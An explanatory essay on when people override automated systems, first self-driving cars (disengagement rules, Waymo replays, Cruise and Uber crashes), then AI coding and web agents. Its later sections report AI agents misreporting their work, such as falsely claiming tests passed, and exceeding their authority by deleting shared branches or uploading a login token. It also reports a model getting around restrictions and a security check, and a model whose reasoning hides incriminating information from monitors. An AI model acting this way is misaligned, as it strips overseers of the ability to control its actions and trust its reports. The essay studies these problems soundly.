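In a hypothetical example, a car makes ten dangerous mistakes in 100,000 miles. Cautious test drivers catch all ten and also take over needlessly 90 times, so the company reports one disengagement per 1,000 miles. More relaxed drivers catch seven and take over needlessly 13 times, so the company reports one per 5,000 miles. The car looks five times better with the relaxed drivers, although they miss three dangerous mistakes.

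When the California DMV released figures for more than 9 million test miles in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), it warned that the reports were not designed for comparing companies. The reports also left out services that had moved from testing to full deployment.

In April 2026, the California DMV dropped disengagement reports because they gave no meaningful insight into safety. Its new regulations instead require companies to report each month every case in which a test driver took over in response to a system failure. This requirement began 120 days after the regulations took effect. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that a failure is a malfunction, including degraded performance, that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving on a sustained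 basis.

If a test driver swerves because he wrongly thinks the car has failed to detect a pedestrian, the takeover will not appear in these reports, since nothing failed. The reports could also omit some takeovers that were needed. If the software runs normally but misjudges one pedestrian, the company might argue that nothing malfunctioned.

Companies must also report hard braking by test vehicles on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more, and any object the car perceived. Braking counts as hard if it exceeds 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second. The car at the crossing brakes at 3.5 metres per second squared, so the stop that alarmed its driver wouldn't be reported either.

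### Replaying what the car would have done

A developer can estimate what would have happened without an intervention by replaying the disengagement in simulation. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo did this for disengagements during 6.1 million miles that its cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators behind the wheel.

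The simulation starts from the car's position, speed and sensor recordings when the operator took over, and runs the software version the car was using. Waymo then checks whether the car's simulated path overlaps with anyone else's recorded path. An overlap doesn't prove there would have been a collision, because other people might have reacted differently if the car had carried on. Waymo therefore replaces their recorded movements with a model of how a person would brake or swerve, and checks again.

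Schwall and colleagues describe a hypothetical car that slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The operator sees that she isn't going to cross, takes over and returns to the original speed. The driver behind has no reason to slow down, so his recorded path runs through the place where the car would have been without the takeover. The model allows for him braking in response. The operator overrides the car because it seems too cautious, unlike the driver at the crossing, who thought his car wasn't cautious enough.

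In more than 99.9% of disengagements, the replay ended without contact. In four of the 29 simulated contacts, another car tried to pass on the right while the Waymo was slowing for a right turn. The Waymo turned across the other car's path in the replays, so the operators were right to take over even if the other drivers were mostly to blame. In two more, a collision happened despite the takeover, but the replay showed that it would have been moderately worse without it. Schwall and colleagues expected none of the 29 to cause severe injuries.

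Schwall and colleagues count every end of automated driving as a disengagement and say that only a tiny fraction had anything to do with safety, so we can't conclude that 99.9% of the takeovers were mistakes. If 29 contacts are less than 0.1% of the total, there were more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles. Under California's narrower definition, Waymo had reported one every 11,000 miles, according to Robohub. The two figures come from different places and years, but the difference in definition probably explains much of the fiftyfold gap.

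A takeover can also be needed when the replay shows no contact. A test for contact can't detect wrongdoing such as passing a school bus with its stop sign out, or passing 30 centimetres from a cyclist, if the car touches nobody.

The results also depend on how fast the simulated people react. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, 15 metres apart, and the one in front brakes to a stop at 6 metres per second squared. If the driver behind brakes equally hard after 0.9 seconds, he stops with 1.5 metres to spare, but if he takes 1.3 seconds, he hits the car in front at about 26 km/h. Waymo's published results use a model that gives one fixed response to each situation, although Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that differences in reaction time can decide whether there is contact.

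*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) notes that it is hard to know how humans would have reacted, and says that Waymo doesn't consider simulation alone enough to decide whether a car is ready.

The bigger problem is that Waymo is judging its own system. Its models of human behaviour are proprietary. Its simulated replays also rely on what the car's own sensors recorded, so they can make a necessary takeover look unnecessary, as in the earlier example of the pedestrian logged as a signpost. California's new rules guard against optimistic replays by requiring companies to report system failures whatever their simulations predict. An independent reviewer with the raw footage could do more by looking for things that both the car and the replay had missed.

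Developers also have a practical reason to separate needed takeovers from needless ones. *DRARL* (2025), which uses takeovers from test cars in Beijing and Guangzhou, tries to identify "casual" disengagements, those with no discernible reason, so that developers don't retrain the car because of them. But when the method finds no reason, the driver may still have reacted to something it missed.

### Drivers of cars already on sale

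The largest set of records here on ordinary drivers of Level 2 cars, who lack test operators' training in supervision, comes from *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. It collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on 2,585 drives, or about six per drive. Many had nothing to do with doubts about the car, and 6,206 were left after the researchers removed turns, lane changes, stops at traffic lights and unclear cases. The drivers had installed openpilot, a driver-assistance system that either drove the car or logged what the factory system did, so they are probably keener on the technology than most drivers.

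To find out what triggered these takeovers, the researchers modelled how the drivers braked after taking over, then applied the model to the moments before each takeover. A takeover was more likely when the car let the gap to the vehicle ahead close faster, relative to the distance left, than the modelled human would have. This happened at the crossing, where the car braked later than its driver would have. The model describes how human drivers brake, so it can't show whether the car would have braked in time.

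Danger often increased at first after a takeover. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the shortest time to collision (the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed) was lower in the next five seconds than in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

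Time to collision can fall after a takeover even when the takeover prevents a crash, so these figures don't show that the takeovers made things worse. Suppose a car is 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second, so the time to collision is 4 seconds. If the driver takes over and his braking needs a second to have any effect, the gap shrinks to 15 metres and the time to collision to 3 seconds. Without the takeover, the car might have braked sooner than he did, or not at all.

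For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (2024), Sina Nordhoff interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance features, who gave several reasons for taking over. Some expected the system to fail, for instance in bad weather, while others took over because it steered erratically or was about to run a red light. Some also took over because a passenger was uneasy, or because the car's behaviour angered other road users and embarrassed the driver. Drivers can therefore trust the car and still override it because of what other people think. Interviews can't show how common each reason is.

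At Level 3 the driver doesn't have to supervise the car, but some people supervise it anyway. In *Acceptance and Trust* (Schwindt-Drews, Storms and colleagues, 2023), 30 people used Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot on a German motorway during commuting hours. The system worked at up to 60 km/h behind another vehicle. Average trust rose from 4.84 to 6.12 on a seven-point scale, and everyone reported feeling safe. Nine participants still felt unable to turn away from the road because they believed they had to monitor the car, though they expected this feeling to pass with practice.

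Participants could not always understand why the system switched off or would not start again. The message "Road section unsuitable" puzzled them because it didn't specify what was unsuitable. Most participants already liked technology, and the system stayed on for an average of only 3.2 minutes at a time. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often Level 3 drivers would take over unprompted in everyday use.

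### Two cars that stopped and then moved

One night in April 2022, San Francisco police stopped a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, because its headlights were off. An officer walked up to it, found nobody inside and turned back towards his patrol car. The Cruise car then drove off across the intersection and pulled over further down the street with its hazard lights on. A bystander's video, in which the car appeared to flee, spread widely. Cruise said that the car had yielded to the police and then moved to the nearest safe place for the stop, as intended, and that police had issued no citation.

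On 2 October 2023, a human hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of another Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet, according to the California State Assembly. In a recall notice the following month, Cruise said the software had mistaken the crash for a side collision and tried to pull out of traffic.

Both cars stopped, then moved towards somewhere the software treated as safer. Moving is sensible after many minor collisions, because other traffic may hit a car stopped in a lane, but it is disastrous when somebody is underneath. The software had not detected that the woman was under the car, and a driver waiting behind might not have known either. He would have seen a car stop after a collision and then pull towards the kerb. If he had watched the 2022 video and accepted Cruise's explanation, he would have had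 some reason to think the movement was harmless.

Suppose that staying in the lane does 1 unit of harm and that moving with a person underneath does 1,000. The threshold rule from the earlier models then suggests that the car should stay where it is if the chance that someone is underneath is more than about one in 1,000. After any contact with a pedestrian, the car can hardly be sure that the chance is lower than that unless a human looks. Cruise changed its software and said that the new version would have stayed still in October 2023. Such a rule makes the car's behaviour safer, but it leaves more cars standing in the road, where they can block an ambulance.

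The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the car dragged the pedestrian. An official who saw only the first part would have thought the car stopped promptly and stayed there.

### Police, firefighters and blocked streets

Police in San Bruno, California, were looking for drunk drivers in September 2025 when a Waymo car made an illegal U-turn. The violation was unambiguous, and they pulled the car over. There was no driver to question, and state law didn't let them issue a citation without one, Land Line reported in *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*. They could only notify the company, according to AutoSpies' *New California Law Allow Police To Ticket Robotaxi Companies For Traffic Violations*.

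Since July 2026, a California officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice to its manufacturer. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer reasonably believed the driving was dangerous. The DMV can then ask for the car's video and sensor data. Judging whether the officer was right to be alarmed requires both this data and the officer's account.

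The California DMV also addressed the kind of confusion that arose in 2022. During a traffic stop, a remote assistant must follow the officer's commands and must not cause the car to move unless the officer directs it. If the car moves anyway, the officer has better grounds for treating the movement as a problem.

In January 2023, a Cruise car drove into the scene of a San Francisco fire and approached the hoses on the ground. Firefighters couldn't get it to stay back until they broke its front window. The car might have stopped by itself, but waiting to find out would have risked losing water at the fire, which is much worse than a broken window.

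The new regulations give emergency crews other options. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the main ones:

- Companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds.
- They must give responders access to manual override systems.
- Local emergency officials can declare an area closed, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes.

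A fire captain who can ask a remote assistant why a car has stopped doesn't have to guess from its behaviour. Under the threshold model, people should make a quick check like this before acting on a suspicion. There is time to ask when a car is blocking a street and a 30-second delay is tolerable, but not when it is about to reach a hose.

Too much caution has also caused trouble. When a power cut in December 2025 put out traffic signals across San Francisco, Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo said that its cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation, and that a surge of these requests had caused delays. A car waiting for confirmation may be working as its designers intended, even though it looks broken down to the driver behind. According to the Assembly's paper, the cars have since had an update to help them handle signals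 in a blackout.

A new California law, SB 1246, lets local authorities penalise robotaxi companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). The maximum fine is $10,000, and companies must provide stronger operator support from 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). Thirty minutes is a very long delay for a fire engine, and the fine gives companies little reason to clear shorter obstructions.

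The DMV can also restrict a whole fleet. Under its previous rules, it could formally respond to a breach only by suspending or revoking a company's permit. In August 2023, the DMV persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily after the company's cars had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire truck. The DMV can now limit where, when and in what weather a company's cars drive. Kelety (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* that the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 after recent incidents, calling the cars an "imminent hazard".

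When a regulator restricts a fleet, its decision replaces thousands of separate decisions by people who each see one car for a few seconds. The regulator has more time and data than they do, but if it is wrong, it stops every permissible trip along with the dangerous ones.

### The takeover that came too late

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data and a video of the operator, who was supposed to be supervising.

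The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected an imminent collision. Uber had programmed the car to then delay braking for one second, because the company worried about false alarms. The operator had been looking at her phone. She took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked only after it.

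Uber's one-second delay was meant to stop the software from intervening needlessly by braking hard for hazards that weren't there. When the car met a real hazard, the delay left it 0.2 seconds to act. The delay made some sense if an attentive human was ready to brake. Uber had also increased its reliance on the person behind the wheel by switching off Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving and, a few months earlier, by going from two operators per car to one.

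An operator who was watching the road could have waited for some time before intervening. The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second. To brake at 3.5 metres per second squared, like the car at the crossing, it would have had to start when it was about 2.9 seconds from Herzberg at that speed. If it had not slowed by then, something was wrong. Full braking, at 7 metres per second squared, could have started as late as 1.4 seconds from her, which would have left the operator nearly a second and a half to react.

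### What these cases can show about causes and frequency

The cause of the Tempe crash is well established because somebody died and federal investigators had the car's data. The 2022 stop in San Francisco harmed nobody, and the public explanation of why the car moved off relies largely on Cruise's own account. Investigators concentrate on the worst outcomes, so the best-documented cases are mostly failures of the car or missed interventions.

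These cases also can't show how often mistaken interventions happen. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, so a handful of reported incidents could mean that such events are rare or that few people report them. In January 2023, San Francisco officials listed emergency calls about driverless cars that had stopped in traffic, some for hours. They thought the true number of stops was much higher, because most of the reported ones happened late at night, when few people were around to see them, and many witnesses wouldn't think of calling 911.

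California's new monthly reports should give a better count of driverless test cars that get stuck in a traffic lane. Companies have to report how long each car was stopped, whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle, and who moved it, including whether a first responder drove it away. But they don't have to report why it stopped. A car that froze at a dark traffic signal could therefore produce the same entry as one that a protester immobilised by putting a traffic cone on its hood, as activists did in 2023.

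## Interruptions of AI software agents

Software agents leave fuller records than cars do, because almost all their actions are commands that can be logged, but the person supervising one often has too much to read. An agent built on a language model can run commands, edit files and send messages for an hour while its user watches a scrolling log, answers requests for approval or looks only at the result.

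In an invented example, a user asks an agent to reorganise the 400 photographs on a company's website. The agent copies them all to a new folder and checks the copies. It then starts deleting the originals one by one, and will update the links on the web pages last. The user sees a column of delete commands but not the copying, which is 600 lines further up, and she presses stop after 150 deletions. No photograph is lost, but 150 are missing from the public site because the pages still link to the old folder, which the agent would have corrected a minute later.

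Her decision was reasonable. If losing the photographs would do 100 units of harm and repairing the site does 5, the override threshold is 5/105, so she should stop the agent if she thinks there is more than about a 5% chance that no backup exists. The agent should have changed the links before deleting anything, so that she could stop it at any point without breaking the site.

An approval request would have helped the user only if it covered the right amount of work. "Delete photo 1?" does not mention the copies, while "Delete 400 originals? The copies are in this folder" shows her where to find them. If she had seen only the result, she could not have interrupted by mistake, but she also could not have prevented a real loss.

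Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Participants understood agents mainly through what they could observe and review, and were less sure about the agents' decisions and use of data behind the scenes. Salerno and colleagues recommend making it clearer which actions can be undone, and letting users distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. The stop button in the example doesn't make that distinction, so it doesn't show the agent whether the user wants to keep the old folder or just check the copies first.

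### How often people approve, interrupt and correct

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the largest set of usage figures, which cover the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Users approve each action by default but can switch to approving everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

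Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop. Anthropic interprets the increase as users switching from checking each step beforehand to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges.

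*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is an independent dataset of almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. It supports Anthropic's figure for interruptions but not another of the company's claims.

| Share of Claude Code turns in which | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The user interrupts the agent | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | 4.5% |
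| The agent stops to ask for clarification | More than the share the user interrupts | About 3% |
| The user objects or corrects after the turn | Not reported | About 46% |

In Anthropic's data, the agent limits itself more often than people limit it, whereas people do most of the limiting in the data from Baumann and colleagues. The two datasets may not measure the same thing, since the agent's reasons for stopping in Anthropic's data include requesting test results and missing passwords. The developers in the second dataset are early adopters of a logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions come from the toolmaker's own project.

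Approval figures are harder to interpret. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic, reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 requests are for something the user wouldn't want. An attentive user who refused all 20, plus 50 harmless ones, would have the same 93% acceptance rate as an inattentive user who refused 7% at random and stopped only one or two of the 20.

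### Were the interruptions needed?

None of these usage studies separates needed interruptions from unneeded ones. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by apparent reason. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In another 7%, the user had already received enough help, and in 5% the requirements had changed. The 17% could easily include unneeded interruptions, because an agent running a long test can look the same as one that has frozen.

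A user may also interrupt an agent because she has changed her mind, which doesn't mean she has misjudged the agent. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) treats additions, revisions and retractions as a normal part of long web tasks. It also cites research in which models did much worse after someone interrupted their reasoning, so an interruption can do harm even if it leaves no files half moved.

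Baumann and colleagues used the logs to look at the last thing an agent did before each interruption. In 14.7% of cases, it had just finished a plan and was about to carry it out, although that step makes up only 0.1% of all agent actions. Users were probably reading the plan and objecting before anything had changed. This fits the earlier argument that clear behaviour can lead people to object earlier, when objecting does less harm.

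Among the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings, one of the two most common problems was that the user had ended the session before the agent could produce anything useful. Some of those users may have prevented damage, while others may have stopped an agent that was about to succeed, but the session gets a low rating in both cases.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find 16,118 episodes of what they call misalignment in 20,574 sessions, some of which came from the first release of the SWE-chat data. An episode counts only if the developer corrected the agent or objected. The count can therefore include good work that a developer wrongly objected to, and it omits harm that nobody noticed.

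Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people using web-browsing agents on 400 tasks for *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*. Most of the reasons people gave for stepping in were ordinary, such as an agent clicking the wrong item or ignoring a price limit. But on tasks they had already had to repeat because of errors, some people stopped the agent early to avoid mistakes, especially ones they could not undo. The students whose simulated car began with ten failures behaved similarly.

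Guo and colleagues trained models to predict when a user would step in, and put them into working agents. Users rated these agents 36.8% more useful than the originals. But the models learned from what users did, and nobody had labelled which interventions were justified. An agent trained this way could learn to ask before every harmless deletion if its users had often panicked at them.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment that measured separately how much required work got done and how much overreach people blocked. The researchers had decided in advance which of a simulated agent's actions the task required and which went beyond the request. Salerno and colleagues report that the 113 participants explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. Rules that participants wrote beforehand blocked less overreach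 than checking each action did. Failure to intervene was evidently a serious problem in this experiment, even though the screen described the action.

Anthropic tested an automated reviewer that approves or blocks Claude Code's actions in place of the user. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. The 17% is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. If 10 in every 10,000 actions were dangerous, a reviewer with these error rates would catch about 8 of them and block about 40 harmless ones, so most of its blocks would be mistaken.

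Mistaken blocks cause little disruption because a block doesn't end the session. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, and the system calls in a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Anthropic says the automated reviewer is a clear improvement for people who would otherwise approve everything, but arguably a step backwards for those who check each action carefully.

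Researchers could judge interruptions by replaying them, as Waymo does with its disengagements. They could restore a copy of the files as they stood when the user pressed stop, let the agent continue 20 times, and count how often it finished the job without doing damage. In the photograph example, nearly every replay would end with a working website. Replays are limited because agents don't always repeat themselves and a copy of the files doesn't include the people who would have received an email. But they would avoid one weakness of the driving replays, because the copied files would be accurate even if the agent had misread them.

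### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its model to behave. It asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct it or shut it down. Claude may disagree, but should do so openly and through legitimate channels. Waiting for a person takes time, so on long tasks Claude should look for ways to keep its choices clear and reversible. Anthropic says a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action. It also wants Claude to make its work easy for people to oversee, because Claude works faster than they do.

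OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in 2025, puts more weight on agreement beforehand. An agent working alone should stay within a scope its user has accepted, which covers what side effects are tolerable and when the agent must check in. It should tell the user about significant side effects and not treat avoiding shutdown as a goal of its own.

An agent that followed either document would probably not have broken the company's website. It would have said that it had checked the copies and was about to delete the originals, then waited, or it would have moved the originals somewhere recoverable.

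An agent that asked its user only before irreversible actions would make fewer requests. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible. At that rate, the agent would ask about eight times in 1,000 actions, and its user might read all eight requests. However, the agent has to know which actions are irreversible. Anthropic's list of reasons for dangerous actions includes an agent mistaking a shared resource for a test copy, and an agent that made this mistake wouldn't realise that it should ask.

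Agents have a mixed record of meeting the aims stated in the documents. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, and found that Claude did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also says that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. Tang and colleagues found that in 38% of their episodes, an agent broke an explicit instruction from the developer. Some of these agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to, so asking more is not always what the user wants. An agent that announced every command would also make the important one harder to notice, which is a textual version of overjustification.

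In 23% of the episodes, the agent misreported its work, for instance by falsely claiming that a test had passed. The rate of misalignment per turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but false reports and disobeyed instructions made up a growing share of the remaining cases. An agent's stated intentions are useful only if they are true, so the message about the photographs should include a link to the folder of copies.

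None of these studies measured whether agents accept being stopped.

### When the alarm was justified

In the photograph example, the user sees delete commands and wrongly fears that they will do harm. Anthropic's internal incident log contains a similar-looking case that ended badly. An agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a program's code) from a shared server. In other incidents, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and another attempted to alter a live database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeager agents that took initiative their users hadn't intended.

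Damage that is hard to reverse seems to be rare in everyday coding. Of the episodes that Tang and colleagues studied, 90.5% only wasted effort or reduced trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those 11, an agent crossed an explicit limit on its authority, such as by publishing a release without confirmation. The figures don't show that the agents were safe when left alone, because people were correcting them throughout. Among the few episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem unprompted in only 3%.

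More capable agents can need less correction and still do more harm when they go wrong. *SWE-Together* (2026), which tests coding agents with simulated users, found that better agents needed fewer corrections. But OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company paused internal use of a model because of what it did on long tasks. Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, whereas this one often kept trying.

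In one test, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system. But the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour getting past the restrictions meant to stop it from posting there, then uploaded its results. An observer who had read only the benchmark's instructions would have thought the upload permissible and missed a real violation, the reverse of what happened with the photographs. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it and used the idea.

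In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on, and worked around a security check that blocked it. OpenAI concluded that each step of a long task can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. A user who approves actions one at a time would struggle to notice this.

Before restoring limited access, the company turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. A mistaken pause is therefore much less disruptive than pressing stop halfway through the deletions, unless it comes in the middle of a delicate step.

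When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged the misconduct they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model's commands were hanging, and it tried to end every process it had permission to end, but the command timed out. A user who saw this would have had good reason to press stop.

OpenAI says it made the first version of the safeguards deliberately conservative and has since tuned them to cause fewer unnecessary interruptions. It hasn't published the number of unnecessary interruptions, so outsiders can't tell how much protection the safeguards provided for each false alarm. The claim that no serious circumvention has happened since also comes from OpenAI itself.

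### Reading an agent's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, in text known as a chain of thought. This text can make an agent easier to understand than a car, since a supervisor can read that the agent is about to delete the originals because it has checked the copies. It can also reveal wrongdoing. When the long-running model worked around the security check, it stated what it was doing both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, and that evidence would have justified stopping it.

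An agent's written reasoning is becoming a weaker source of evidence in at least one important model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to escape detection, it sometimes did.

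OpenAI stresses that the finding comes largely from such tests, and that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol did. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct. If the flags depend partly on reading the model's reasoning, some of that drop could be because the reasoning reveals less. The improvement may still be real, since OpenAI also reports fewer destructive actions in realistic browsing and office tasks.

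Several safety researchers told Fortune (2026) that they were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly and can do more of its work without writing it down. They worried most that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

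Even readable reasoning can mislead a supervisor who wants reassurance. Anthropic's automated reviewer receives only the user's requests and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's prose because an agent might produce a persuasive excuse for a dangerous action. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the output of its commands, the reviewer did worse at recognising overeager actions. This supports Benn and Grastien's view that a machine sometimes has to show its respect for a norm through its actions.

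The choice can lead to mistakes in cases like the deleted photographs. A reviewer restricted in this way would see the commands that copied and checked the files, but not whether the check had succeeded, so it might block a harmless deletion or allow one that followed a failed backup. A human supervisor can open the new folder and count the pictures if the agent waits long enough.
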